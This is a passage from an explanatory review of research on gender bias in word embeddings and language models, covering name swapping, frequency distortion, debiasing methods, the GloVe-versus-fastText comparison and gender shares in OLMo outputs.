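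Much of the measured bias remained when Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, randomly swapped gendered words in Wikipedia. Whenever a word from a list of 75 pairs appeared, they swapped it for its partner with a probability of 50%, then trained new GloVe vectors. On a WEAT comparison of career and family words, the effect size fell from 1.62 to 1.16. When they swapped every listed word, it was 1.03. The last result is puzzling because a complete swap gives "she" all the old neighbours of "he", which should have reversed the sign of a test based on these words.

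Dev and Phillips got a clearer result from a second test, in which they ranked occupations by closeness to an average male vector and to an average female vector, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the occupations came in the same order in both. After the random flipping, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.98 with ordinary gender words but fell from 0.83 to 0.71 with first names, which the program had not flipped. The flipping had worked for the words on the list, but gender differences remained in the names.

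Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, therefore swapped names as well. They paired 2,500 male with 2,500 female first names from US records, matched by frequency and by how exclusively one sex used them, so that "James" would not become a rare name such as "Sybil". They tried adding a swapped copy of the text and, to avoid duplication, swapping a random half of the documents instead. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for word2vec vectors trained on Gigaword, a news corpus, and on Wikipedia.

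| | Gigaword, maths or arts | Gigaword, science or arts | Wikipedia, maths or arts | Wikipedia, science or arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Copy with gender words swapped | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Copy with names swapped too | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Half the documents swapped, with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Swapping names and gender words removed most of the bias from the news vectors, but on Wikipedia the effect sizes stayed above 1. These effect sizes may overstate the remaining bias, because WEAT, like SC-WEAT, divides by a standard deviation and can give a large effect size even when the differences between cosines are tiny. The raw difference in cosines would be more informative here.

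Hall Maudslay and colleagues also checked whether the most gendered words still formed separate groups. After they swapped gendered words, including names, in half the documents, a measure of how neatly the words clustered by their original gender fell by 58% for Gigaword and 39% for Wikipedia. But a program trained on 1,000 of these words still predicted whether others had been male or female in the original Wikipedia vectors with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

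Some of this grouping has little to do with gender. The researchers note that "engineer" and "car" are related regardless of gender. Exchanging "he" and "she" doesn't change the sports words in sports pages or remove "vanilla" from recipes, so clusters like those that Caliskan and colleagues found could remain even if their words were no closer to one gender than the other.

Swapping should also remove masculine generics, since every "he" for an unknown person gains a matching "she". But the word lists can bring the default back. The original method pairs "manager" with "manageress", for example. Swapping them treats "manager" as a word for men, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this perpetuates a male reading of a word that has become neutral.

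## Is the male lean of frequent words in the text or in the method?

In GloVe, the share of words that lean male falls as less frequent words are included, from 93% of the 100 most frequent words to 77% of the top 1,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to web text, in which the most common concepts are associated with men. But a method that placed frequent words near "he" for reasons unrelated to meaning would produce the same decline. One way to tell these explanations apart is to train vectors on text stripped of meaning.

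### Gender scores from shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues began with two sets of ready-made vectors: GloVe vectors learned from Wikipedia and news text, and word2vec vectors learned from Google News. They scored each word by its average cosine with the eight female words of SC-WEAT minus its average cosine with the eight male words. They then grouped the words by frequency and divided each group's mean score by the standard deviation of the scores within it. (SC-WEAT divides by the spread over the sixteen gender words instead, so the two kinds of effect size aren't comparable.)

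In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male with large effect sizes, and rarer words leaned female with medium to large effects. In word2vec, only about the 100 most frequent words had a large male lean, and less frequent words had a small female lean.

Researchers can't tell from pretrained vectors alone where such a pattern comes from, so they trained new GloVe and word2vec vectors on the English Wikipedia, where frequent words again leaned male. They then trained vectors on five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Shuffling destroys the sentences but doesn't change how often each word occurs. In a shuffled copy, "war" appears next to "he" more often than next to "she" only because "he" is more common. If gender scores depended on context alone, they should average zero in such a corpus.

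In both GloVe and word2vec, the male lean grew with word frequency, and the effect sizes were large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. About 11,800 of the 222,000 words in the vocabulary are that common. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec.

If the scores in a group follow a bell curve, a mean 0.8 standard deviations below zero puts 79% of the words on the male side. Random text can therefore produce a share about as lopsided as the 77%. The comparison is rough because Valentini and colleagues averaged each word's score over the five copies, which reduces the random scatter and makes the effect sizes larger than a single copy would give.

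The researchers also tried the PMI measure, which adjusts for how common the gender words are. Its results did not clearly depend on word frequency, but they leaned slightly male at every frequency, in both the original and the shuffled text. Because the lean also appears in shuffled text, it is weak evidence that Wikipedia's sentences themselves lean male.

Some of this remaining lean may come from small counts. A word that occurs 100 times has about 2,000 neighbours within ten words on either side, and in shuffled Wikipedia about 10 of these will be female gender words and 29 male. When a count varies at random, its logarithm is on average slightly too low, and the error is larger for smaller counts, so it affects the female side more. For common words, with counts in the thousands, the error practically disappears, but the lean stayed about the same. Valentini and colleagues suspect that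 the surplus of male words is responsible here too, but they don't explain how.

### Why frequent words end up near "he"

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) studied how frequency affects similarity between words, regardless of gender. They trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia and compared 500 random word pairs for each combination of frequency ranges. Pairs of frequent words had higher cosines than pairs from any other combination. The same pattern appeared in shuffled text, where words have no grammatical roles, so the similar roles of many frequent words cannot fully explain it. The pattern persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, and when they measured straight-line distance instead of cosines.

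The likely reason is how the programs learn. Each word starts with a random vector, which the program adjusts as it goes through the text. In a shuffled corpus, frequent words all occur next to nearly the same broad sample of the vocabulary, so their vectors become alike. A rare word has few neighbours, so its vector depends on which ones it happens to have. In word2vec, the vectors of rare words had probably barely moved after the first pass through the text. With each further pass, frequency accounted for more of the difference between vectors.

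In ordinary text, meaning also shapes the vectors, but some of the effect of frequency remains. Suppose that one direction in the vectors tracks frequency, and that every vector has length 1. A frequent word such as "time" might have a value of 0.5 in this direction, "he" 0.4 and "she" 0.3. If the three words are otherwise unrelated, their cosines are the products of these values:

- "time" and "he": 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
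- "time" and "she": 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

"Time" leans male by 0.05, although nothing in the text connects it with men. In the earlier SC-WEAT example, a gap of this size was enough for a "large" association. A rare word with a value of −0.2 would have cosines of −0.08 with "he" and −0.06 with "she", so it would lean female by 0.02. This is the pattern in GloVe, where frequent words lean male and rare words lean female.

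SC-WEAT uses sixteen gender words, and most of the nouns among them are about as common as their counterparts, which should weaken the effect. But the female list also includes the rare word "hers". If "she" is paired with "he" and "her" with "his", "hers" is paired with "him", which is more than 300 times as common in Wikipedia. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts the same, the male words are 3.1 times as common as the female words, but only 1.6 times as common without "hers" and "him".

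"Hers" is rare partly because of English grammar. People write "her book" but "the book is hers", while they use "his" in both cases. Much of the imbalance between the two lists may therefore have little to do with how often people mention women.

### Making "he" rarer

Shuffling shows that frequency alone can create a gender lean, but not how much frequency affects word scores in real sentences. To measure this, Valentini and colleagues randomly dropped Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred 1 million times instead of 11.8 million, then 100,000 times, then 10,000. The count of "she" fell only from about 3.5 million to 3.3 million. Because the sentences were dropped at random, the remaining ones with "he", though far fewer, should describe men in much the same way as before.

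The researchers trained new vectors on each version and scored 4,384 words, with "she" and "he" as the only gender words. The three programs reacted differently:

| Program | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | moved towards "she" | moved towards "he" |
| fastText | moved towards "she" | moved towards "she" |
| word2vec | moved towards "she" | hardly moved |

GloVe had the strongest distortion, because both the level of the scores and the order of the words changed. Frequent words stayed near whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved towards the less common one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as female, more so than "hostess", while "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". In fastText, the whole vocabulary shifted together, until words in every frequency range scored as female on average. A researcher who looked at a single word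 in these vectors could mistake the general shift for a property of that word.

Cutting "he" to 10,000 occurrences also leaves much less text for learning the word's vector. A noisier vector has cosines closer to zero, which by itself would make most words look more female. This could explain part of the shift in fastText, but not why rare words in GloVe moved towards "he".

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping "he" and dropping sentences with "she". As expected, frequent words in GloVe moved towards "he" and rare words towards "she". In word2vec, frequent words again leaned towards the more common pronoun. The fastText results did not mirror those of the first experiment, and the researchers write that they have no hypothesis about why.

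The results were similar for "African" and "European", and for "rich" and "poor", so the distortion isn't specific to gender. It can also mislead researchers who use vectors to study society. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that anti-Black bias in vectors from regional text correlated with racial animus, but the frequency of Black names relative to White names explained the correlations. Where few Black people lived, their names were rarer in the text, and the vectors scored as more biased.

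### How much of the 77% could be distortion?

The results for the 2014 GloVe vectors look much like what the distortion would produce, with the share of male-associated words highest among the most frequent words. The associations of those frequent words are also mostly weak, as expected if frequency shifted nearly all of them slightly in the same direction.

But the distortion should also make rare words lean female, and in the 2022 study the words ranked from 10,001 to 100,000 are still 54% male. This may be because those words aren't rare. GloVe's web text is about 500 times as large as Wikipedia, so if word frequencies follow a similar pattern in both, even the 100,000th word occurs roughly 150,000 times. It is unclear whether the effect depends on a word's count or its rank. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that rank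 matters more than raw frequency for the input vectors of language models, but GloVe learns differently.

The male share also falls in fastText, from 83% of the top 100 words to 65% of the top 1,000 and 58% of the top 10,000, then levels off at 57% of the top 100,000. A shift across the whole vocabulary, like the one in the first experiment with "he", could keep the share above half. This explanation is weaker than the one for GloVe, because the experiment with "she" did not give matching results and Valentini and colleagues did not compute gender scores for fastText on shuffled text.

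There are also two reasons to think that the distortion is weaker in the vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used than in the shuffling experiments. First, those vectors come from Common Crawl, while the shuffled corpora all come from Wikipedia. Common Crawl has a smaller surplus of male pronouns, so "he" probably has less of an advantage there. Second, scores are more spread out in real text. In shuffled text they all start close to zero, so a shift of 0.05 can change the sign of most words, but it won't change the sign of a word that is strongly female because of its meaning. The shuffling results therefore can't be converted into a share of the 77%.

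Caliskan and colleagues could also reply that the distortion reflects a real inequality. If words for men and women were equally common, frequency alone would not move other frequent words closer to the male ones. Masculine generics may add to the effect, because each "he" used for an unknown person makes "he" more frequent and therefore closer to other frequent words in the embedding. A masculine default in the text could then make "time" or "with" lean male even if the text never links either word to men.

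This would partly support the claim that men are over-represented in web text, but only indirectly, and counting words is a more direct measure. A common word's gender score reflects both how often men and women are mentioned and how they are described. The rarity of "hers" also affects the score, for reasons unrelated to either.

This problem probably affects the male lean of words such as "person" and "someone" less, because that lean remained when Bailey and colleagues removed "he", "she" and their other forms. But they did not test their lists on shuffled text, so frequency could still have some effect.

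### Correcting for frequency

Before the 2022 study, *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that word frequency interferes with attempts to remove gender from word vectors. The usual method, Hard Debias, finds a "gender direction" from the differences between pairs such as "boy" and "girl", then subtracts this direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral. Wang and colleagues trained GloVe on a news corpus, duplicated the sentences containing "boy", and retrained it. The difference between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with only 1.8% for "man" and "woman". The direction from "girl" to "boy" also shifted relative to the other pairs.

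Wang and colleagues' remedy removes a component related to frequency before it removes the gender direction. Earlier research had found that the directions in which word vectors vary most tend to reflect frequency. They tried removing each of these directions in turn, applied Hard Debias, and checked how well a clustering program could still separate 500 male-leaning words from 500 female-leaning ones. They kept the version in which the program separated the two groups least accurately.

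The table gives their results for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. In the first row, 50% would mean the program could no longer tell the two groups apart. The other rows are WEAT effect sizes.

| | Original vectors | Hard Debias | Frequency component removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, top 1,000 words per gender | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Career or family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Maths or arts | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
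| Science or arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The extra step made the words harder to separate but hardly changed the WEAT results. Frequency could still have a sizable effect on SC-WEAT, because an effect that cancels out in WEAT remains in the score of a single word.

The component they removed may also contain more than frequency, since they chose it for how well removing it hid gender. It was the second-largest component in GloVe but the eighth in word2vec, so other researchers have no standard component to subtract. Caliskan and colleagues cite this research and acknowledge that frequency affects the gender direction, but they do not correct for it in their own counts.

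Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the measure instead of the vectors. Their dot-product measure is called relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single pair of gender words, it is:

RIPA(w) = w · (she − he) / |she − he|

Because RIPA doesn't divide by the separate lengths of the vectors for "she" and "he", the words' frequencies cancel in an ideal word2vec embedding.

For the frequencies to cancel in GloVe, the extra number it learns for each word alongside the vector must also equal the logarithm of the word's count. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite this equality as a conjecture. A more basic problem is that frequency also changes the direction of real vectors, as the experiment with "boy" shows. "She − he" may then contain a difference in frequency as well as in gender, and RIPA would measure both. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested RIPA only on ordinary Wikipedia text, so its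 behavior on shuffled text is unknown.

Valentini and colleagues suggest two simpler remedies. Researchers can choose lists of male and female words with similar average frequencies, or randomly duplicate documents before training until the two lists are equally common. They warn that balancing every word at once is difficult when the lists are long. Judging by the Wikipedia counts, replacing just "hers" and "him" in SC-WEAT with a better-matched pair would remove more than half of the imbalance.

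*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes another method, which calculates a margin of error for GloVe vectors and for the bias scores based on them. This would show how much the vector for a rare word such as "hers" adds to the uncertainty of a gender score. It would not correct the distortion, which is systematic and so shifts the whole interval along with the score.

### The same count in newer models

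In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo repeated the frequency analysis with five newer embedding models. They took the most frequent words from GloVe's vocabulary, removed numbers and grammatical words such as "the", and gave each model the remaining words one at a time. The table shows the percentage of words that leaned male, with the 2022 results for comparison.

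| | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 93 | 77 | 65 | 55 |
| fastText | 83 | 65 | 58 | 57 |
| BGE | 86 | 79 | 66 | 54 |
| Cohere | 79 | 71 | 66 | 67 |
| Google | 69 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Microsoft | 83 | 80 | 81 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 38 | 36 | 33 | 37 |

BGE, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, comes closest to the GloVe pattern. Its last figure is uncertain because the paper's chart gives 54% and the table gives 46%. The male share also declines in Cohere's model, but it is almost flat in Google's and slightly higher for the longest list in Microsoft's. In OpenAI's model, most words lean female at every list length.

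The decline appears clearly in only one of the five models. If it were simply a property of written English, it should appear in most models trained on large amounts of English text. This suggests that the choice of model has a large influence on both the direction of the lean and its relation to frequency. But the models also differ in their training text and training method, and Chuthamsatid and colleagues did not control for frequency. They used GloVe's ranking for all five models, although a word that is common in GloVe's web pages may be less common in another model's training text.

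## Did the web become less male between 2014 and 2017?

Among the five newer models, the share of the thousand most common words that lean male ranges from 36% to 80%. The shares for GloVe and fastText are much closer together, at 77% and 65%, but Caliskan and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in the web. GloVe's text dates from 2014 or earlier and fastText's from May 2017, so they suggest that the representation of women improved in between. They add that this fits the slow change in gender bias that psychologists have found with implicit association tests.

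### Where the two sets differ

Here are the full fastText results. As in the earlier GloVe table, each pair gives the number of words closer to the female list, then the number closer to the male list.

| Most frequent words | Any lean | At least 0.20 | At least 0.50 | At least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 / 83 | 4 / 44 | 1 / 8 | 1 / 4 |
| 1,000 | 349 / 651 | 182 / 411 | 73 / 137 | 27 / 39 |
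| 10,000 | 4,236 / 5,764 | 2,844 / 4,164 | 1,399 / 2,139 | 683 / 922 |
| 100,000 | 43,397 / 56,603 | 32,945 / 45,069 | 20,516 / 28,563 | 12,178 / 15,398 |

(In the last pair, men's share is 56%. The published table has 66%, which must be a misprint because it gives women 44%.)

fastText does not have fewer strongly gendered words than GloVe. In both sets, exactly 66 of the top thousand words score at least 0.80 in one direction or the other. fastText just divides them more evenly, with 39 male and 27 female words, compared with 49 and 17 in GloVe.

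The next table compares the percentage of words that lean male. The last two columns leave out the words already counted in the rows above.

| Most frequent words | GloVe, whole list | fastText, whole list | GloVe, added words only | fastText, added words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 83 | 93 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 65 | 76 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 58 | 64 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 57 | 54 | 56 |

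fastText is less male for the common words but slightly more male for the 90,000 rarest. If web pages had simply come to mention women more, we would expect the male share to fall at every level. Instead, the share drops steeply with rank in GloVe and hardly changes in fastText after the first thousand words.

This looks more like a difference in how the two programs handle word frequency, which distorts GloVe's vectors the most. The Stanford NLP Group, which develops GloVe, notes on its download page that the vectors show long-range trends with word frequency that are "unlikely to have a linguistic origin". An improvement limited to common words is still possible, but the results give no specific evidence for it.

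The ratings of pleasant and powerful words are another reason for doubt. Caliskan and colleagues scored almost exactly the same 20,000 words in both sets of vectors, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. Male words correlated more strongly with dominance in GloVe, and female words correlated more strongly with pleasantness in fastText. If the date explained these differences too, the link between men and power would have weakened by about two-thirds in three years, while the link between women and pleasantness doubled. It seems more likely that the two sets of vectors measure these associations differently.

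### Different pages

Common Crawl, which collects samples of the web, has changed how it chooses pages. In the slide deck *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the archive's engineers, describes three phases. Until 2012, the crawler ranked pages with PageRank, a measure based on links. From 2013 to 2016, it worked from lists of addresses donated by the search engine blekko, partly to avoid spam and pornography. Since 2017, it has used harmonic centrality, which favours sites that can be reached from many others in a few clicks.

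GloVe's text therefore comes from the first phase, the second, or both, and fastText's comes from the third. According to Common Crawl's *May 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017), the crawler looked for new pages that month by starting from the 25 million highest-ranked hosts, and it added about 500 million addresses that had never been in the archive. Some of these addresses were within three links of a home page, and others were a random sample from the sites' own lists of pages.

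Only about 40% of the addresses in the May snapshot also appeared in the April one, though people's writing had hardly had time to change. This turnover need not affect the gender balance, since two random samples of the same web should look alike. But a new selection method might bring in more recipes and fewer discussion boards, and the share of male-leaning words could then fall without anyone writing differently about men or women.

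A corpus's date is also the date its text was collected, and many of the pages that the crawler saved in 2017 were probably several years old. If a third of the text was written after 2014 and the rest had not changed, women's share of all pronouns would have to be about three percentage points higher in the new text than in the old to raise the overall share by one point.

### Different cleaning

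In *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017) prepared the fastText corpus by keeping only English documents, discarding those of low quality, and removing repeated sentences. This left 630 billion words, so the May snapshot must have held more.

Much less is known about GloVe's 840 billion tokens. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, a report from the Stanford group, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) acknowledge that the original developers did not carefully document the exact data versions or preprocessing.

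Each of these cleaning steps could affect the results:

- **Language.** English accounted for only 44% of Common Crawl's pages in 2018, according to Nagel. One of GloVe's male clusters consists of foreign words such as "del" and "que", which suggests that a fair amount of foreign text remained. Removing it would push such words down the frequency list and could make the most frequent words look less male.
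- **Repeated sentences.** A line such as "Add to cart" may appear on millions of pages. Once a program removes duplicates, it counts only once, which changes both the frequency of its words and the contexts from which the program learns their vectors.
- **Tokenization.** The program that splits text into words decides, for instance, whether "don't" is one word or two. Mikolov and colleagues used a script from a machine translation project called Moses.

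As a result, the thousand most frequent words differ between the two sets. For their study of technology companies, Caliskan and colleagues used only words that were on both lists. They did not do this for the frequency counts, so some of the difference between 77% and 65% may come from comparing different words.

### Different learning

GloVe learns from counts of word pairs, while fastText learns by predicting words. Each program's settings can also noticeably change the vectors it produces from the same text. When Mikolov and colleagues trained several versions on the same Common Crawl text, accuracy on analogy questions rose from 76% to 85% after they joined common phrases such as "New York" into single units and gave different weights to different positions in the sentence.

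One setting directly affects the balance between "he" and "she". To stop very common words from dominating, fastText randomly skips some of their occurrences. It discards each occurrence of a word with probability:

p = 1 − √(t / f)

Here f is the word's share of the corpus, and t is a threshold, which Mikolov and colleagues set at 0.00001. If the corpus has N words, the word occurs N × f times, and the program keeps about N × f × √(t / f) of them, or N × √(t × f). The number kept is proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so if one word is four times as common as another, the program keeps only about twice as many occurrences of it, provided both words are above the threshold.

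In Wikipedia, "he" makes up about 0.7% of the words and "she" about 0.2%. fastText would keep about 4% of the occurrences of "he" and 7% of those of "she", so the ratio between them would fall from 3.4 to 1.8. The ratio of "him" to "hers" would fall from over 300 to about 30, because fastText would skip most occurrences of "him", while "hers" is rare enough that it would keep every occurrence.

GloVe limits the influence of very common word pairs on its training, but it is still trained to match their full counts. Even with identical text, fastText therefore learns from a more even balance of male and female words than GloVe does. This alone could make common words lean less towards men. It doesn't remove the influence of frequency entirely, since Valentini and colleagues also found the distortion in fastText.

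It is also unclear which fastText vectors Caliskan and colleagues used. fastText's download page, *English word vectors*, offers two files trained on Common Crawl, each with 2 million words from 600 billion tokens (apparently the 630 billion, rounded down). For one of them, the program also learned vectors for fragments of three to six letters and added the average of a word's fragment vectors to the word's own vector. Caliskan and colleagues' description fits both files, and they cite Mikolov and colleagues in one place and an earlier paper about word fragments in another.

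When word vectors are built using fragments of words, shared spelling can make two words more similar regardless of how people use them. "This" contains "his", "many" contains "man", and "person" contains "son", while "there" and "other" contain "her". The two lists of gender words also become more similar, because "woman" contains "man" and "female" contains "male". It is hard to predict whether these overlaps would raise or lower the share of words that lean male, but GloVe has no equivalent effect.

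### Why the date can't be separated from the method

Two programs and two dates make four combinations, and Caliskan and colleagues had results for only two of them. They lacked results for GloVe on the 2017 text and fastText on the 2014 text. The table shows three ways to fill these gaps. All of its figures are invented except the 77% and 65%.

| | GloVe, 2014 text | GloVe, 2017 text | fastText, 2014 text | fastText, 2017 text |
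|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text matters | 77 | 65 | 77 | 65 |
| Only the program matters | 77 | 77 | 65 | 65 |
| The text became more male | 77 | 82 | 60 | 65 |

All three rows are consistent with the published results. In the last row, the web becomes *more* male between 2014 and 2017, but fastText gives lower figures than GloVe for any given text, which hides the increase.

The comparison by Bailey and colleagues has the same problem. They used GloVe to check their method, not to look for a change over time, and their results are mixed. Words for people in general lean male more strongly in GloVe, but the 538 personality traits lean male slightly more in fastText.

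For a proper test, researchers would train the same program, with the same settings, on text from several dates. The text is available from Common Crawl, which had released monthly samples of about 2 billion pages each since 2014 (Nagel, 2016). Researchers would need to filter every sample the same way and score the same list of words in each. They could also compare only websites that appear in every sample, so that changes in which sites the crawler visits are not mistaken for changes in writing.

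Repeated runs would be necessary because the programs start from random vectors and give slightly different results each time. If five runs on the same text gave male shares between 63% and 67%, a fall from 66% to 64% the following year would be weak evidence of a real change. Several snapshots from each year would also help, because a single one can be unusual. In October 2017, for example, the crawler archived 56 million pages from a network of spam sites, about 1.5% of that month's total.

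This need not take much computing. Common Crawl shuffles pages before saving them, so each file in a snapshot is close to a random sample of the whole. One per cent of the May 2017 snapshot's 56,788 files would contain roughly 30 million pages, or around 6 billion words after cleaning them as Mikolov and colleagues did. That is as much text as the Stanford group used for its 2014 vectors from Wikipedia and news. Researchers could train on several such samples from the same month to see how much the results vary before they compare years.

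Two further checks would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers could train vectors on a shuffled copy of each sample to see how much of any change comes from word frequencies alone. They could also track pleasantness scores, which should not change much. Caliskan and colleagues cite earlier work by Autumn Toney-Wails and Aylin Caliskan, which found that the pleasantness of words was consistent across programs and periods while social biases varied. If pleasantness scores shifted as much as gender scores from one snapshot to the next, the cause would probably be the corpus or the training.

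### GloVe retrained on newer text

The closest thing to such a test is the new pair of GloVe models that Carlson and colleagues trained in 2024. They used the original program, so the learning method is no longer a problem, but the new corpora differ from the originals in more than their dates.

The larger model has 220 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus that Thaler and colleagues used to count gendered words near occupations. Its counterpart from 2014 is the 840-billion-token model that Caliskan and colleagues studied. That model came only from Common Crawl, while nearly a third of the new text comes from the discussion site Reddit:

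| Source | Tokens (billions) | Collected up to |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 87.2 | 2023 |
| C4 (web pages) | 60.0 | 2019 |
| Reddit | 68.9 | 2023 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 2.3 | 2023 |

Nagel notes that Common Crawl leaves out significant parts of the web, such as social media, because its crawler skips sites that disallow crawling. The earlier model may therefore have been trained on little text like Reddit's. A change in gender scores could come from Reddit discussions rather than from any change in web pages.

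The new model also ignores capitalization, while the 2014 model treats "Mark" and "mark" as separate words. Combining them would probably make "mark" look more male, because some of its occurrences would be a man's name. The same applies to "will" and "frank", while "rose" and "grace" would probably look more female. The capitalized words in the female clusters, such as "CLICK" and "FREE", would no longer have separate entries.

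The smaller 2024 model is a better match for its 2014 counterpart. Both use Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of news reports, and both ignore capitalization. But Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size, so Carlson and colleagues included Gigaword twice to restore the balance. Gigaword now makes up about 74% of the text, and its articles date from 1994 to 2010. Any change since 2014 in how people write about women would therefore have to show up in the remaining quarter, which comes from Wikipedia.

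Carlson and colleagues tested the new vectors on analogies, word similarity, and recognizing names in text, but did not test them for gender bias. The new vocabulary includes "metoo", "girlboss", "nonbinary" and "mansplains", so the corpora do capture recent developments. These words show that people were discussing gender, but not whether they mentioned women more often or described them differently.

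The similarity tests also show why a change in scores would need careful interpretation. On a test with 3,000 word pairs, the correlation between cosines and people's judgments of similarity fell from 0.74 for the 2014 version of the smaller model to 0.69 for the 2024 version. The new vectors were better at recognizing near-synonyms such as "cemetery" and "graveyard", but worse at looser relationships such as "potato" and "tomato" or "daffodil" and "tulip".

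The relationship between potatoes and tomatoes presumably didn't change much between 2014 and 2024, so the cosines changed because of differences in the corpus or the training. Gender scores for words such as "war" and "kitchen" depend on similarly loose relationships and could change for the same reason. Running SC-WEAT on both versions of the smaller model would be easy, since the vectors are public and the sixteen gender words are lower-case. But to interpret the results, researchers would first need to know how much the scores of unrelated words had changed.

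Another simple check is to compare the two Common Crawl models from the original release on the Stanford group's download page, one trained on 42 billion tokens and the other on 840 billion. Both were made with the same program from the same archive, but they differ in size and in whether they distinguish capital letters. If the share of male-leaning words differed by ten points between these two, a 12-point difference between GloVe and fastText would not be surprising.

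### Studies over longer periods

Three years is a short time for a language to change, and other researchers have used word vectors to study much longer periods. Caliskan and colleagues cite work by Nikhil Garg and colleagues on a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes in the United States, and a study by Tessa Charlesworth and colleagues of 200 years of books. The study of books found that stereotypes about racial and ethnic groups had stayed about equally positive or negative throughout. Another study led by Charlesworth covered books, films, television and conversations for children and adults from various periods, and found gender stereotypes in every corpus.

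All three concern stereotypes, so they can't show whether the web came to mention women more often. Stereotypes could persist or weaken regardless of how often women were mentioned. Implicit association tests have the same limitation because they measure what people associate with women and men, not how often people write about them.

Using the same program for every period would remove one problem with comparing GloVe and fastText, but word frequencies would still affect the results. When Valentini and colleagues made "he" rarer in text from Wikipedia, common words moved towards "she". If books mention women more often now than a century ago, that alone could make common words seem more female than before.

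Pronoun counts are more informative about representation. In Leavy and colleagues' figures for *The Guardian*, the ratio of male to female pronouns fell from 4 to 1 in 2009 to about 2.3 to 1 in 2018. This substantial drop, over a period that includes the years between the two corpora, makes Caliskan and colleagues' suggestion plausible. But a single British newspaper is a tiny part of the web, and its editors may have deliberately tried to cover more women.

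Researchers could use the same method to count pronouns in each Common Crawl snapshot, without training any vectors. If the ratio of male to female pronouns fell on a fixed set of websites, the most obvious explanation would be that those sites mentioned men less often relative to women, but a decline in the masculine default could also contribute. Writers who replace a generic "he" with "they" reduce the number of male pronouns without mentioning women any more often. Counting nouns such as "man" and "woman" as well would help to separate the two explanations, because a switch from "he" to "they" would leave those counts unchanged.

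## Do language models trained on web text inherit the male default?

Language models learn from the same kind of web pages as GloVe and fastText, but they also generate text, which makes a masculine default easier to test for. A researcher can ask a model for a story about a plumber without stating the plumber's gender, then see whether it uses "he" or "she".

The source of a chatbot's answer is harder to trace, because a chatbot goes through several kinds of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict words in web pages, books and other documents. Developers then fine-tune it on example instructions and answers. Later they may train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, or reward it for solving problems that a program can check. Any of these stages could change how the model writes about women and men. Few companies publish their training data, so most studies that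 trace a pattern to its source use small open models.

### From Dolma to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues, who counted gendered words near 220 occupations in Dolma, also tested OLMo 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 2.46 trillion tokens of that corpus. For each occupation, they gave the model 23 sentence openings to continue, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". Some openings were neutral, some flattering and some critical. They collected 50 continuations of each opening under each of four settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

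They also tested two fine-tuned versions: OLMo 7B SFT, trained on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. The three models produced over 3 million texts. The researchers labeled a text female if all its gendered words were female and male if they were all male, and discarded the rest.

The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the output was above or below their share in Dolma.

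| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Women's share was even smaller in the base model's output than in Dolma, and cleaning was the only sector where it rose. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the imbalance in its training text, but their counting method may explain part of the gap. In Dolma they counted individual words, so a sentence about a male surgeon and his sister added to both the male and female totals. In the output they excluded any text that mentioned both men and women. Suppose 70% of gendered words are male and every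 text contains two of them, picked at random. Then 49% of texts have only male words and 9% have only female words, so men's share of the remaining texts is 84%. Real texts tend to repeat the same pronoun, which makes the effect smaller.

Fine-tuning shifted the output toward women. In architecture and engineering, women's share was roughly 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model's output and 70% in the output of OLMo 7B Instruct. Women's share changed much less in construction and repair, so these jobs remained more male than the others.

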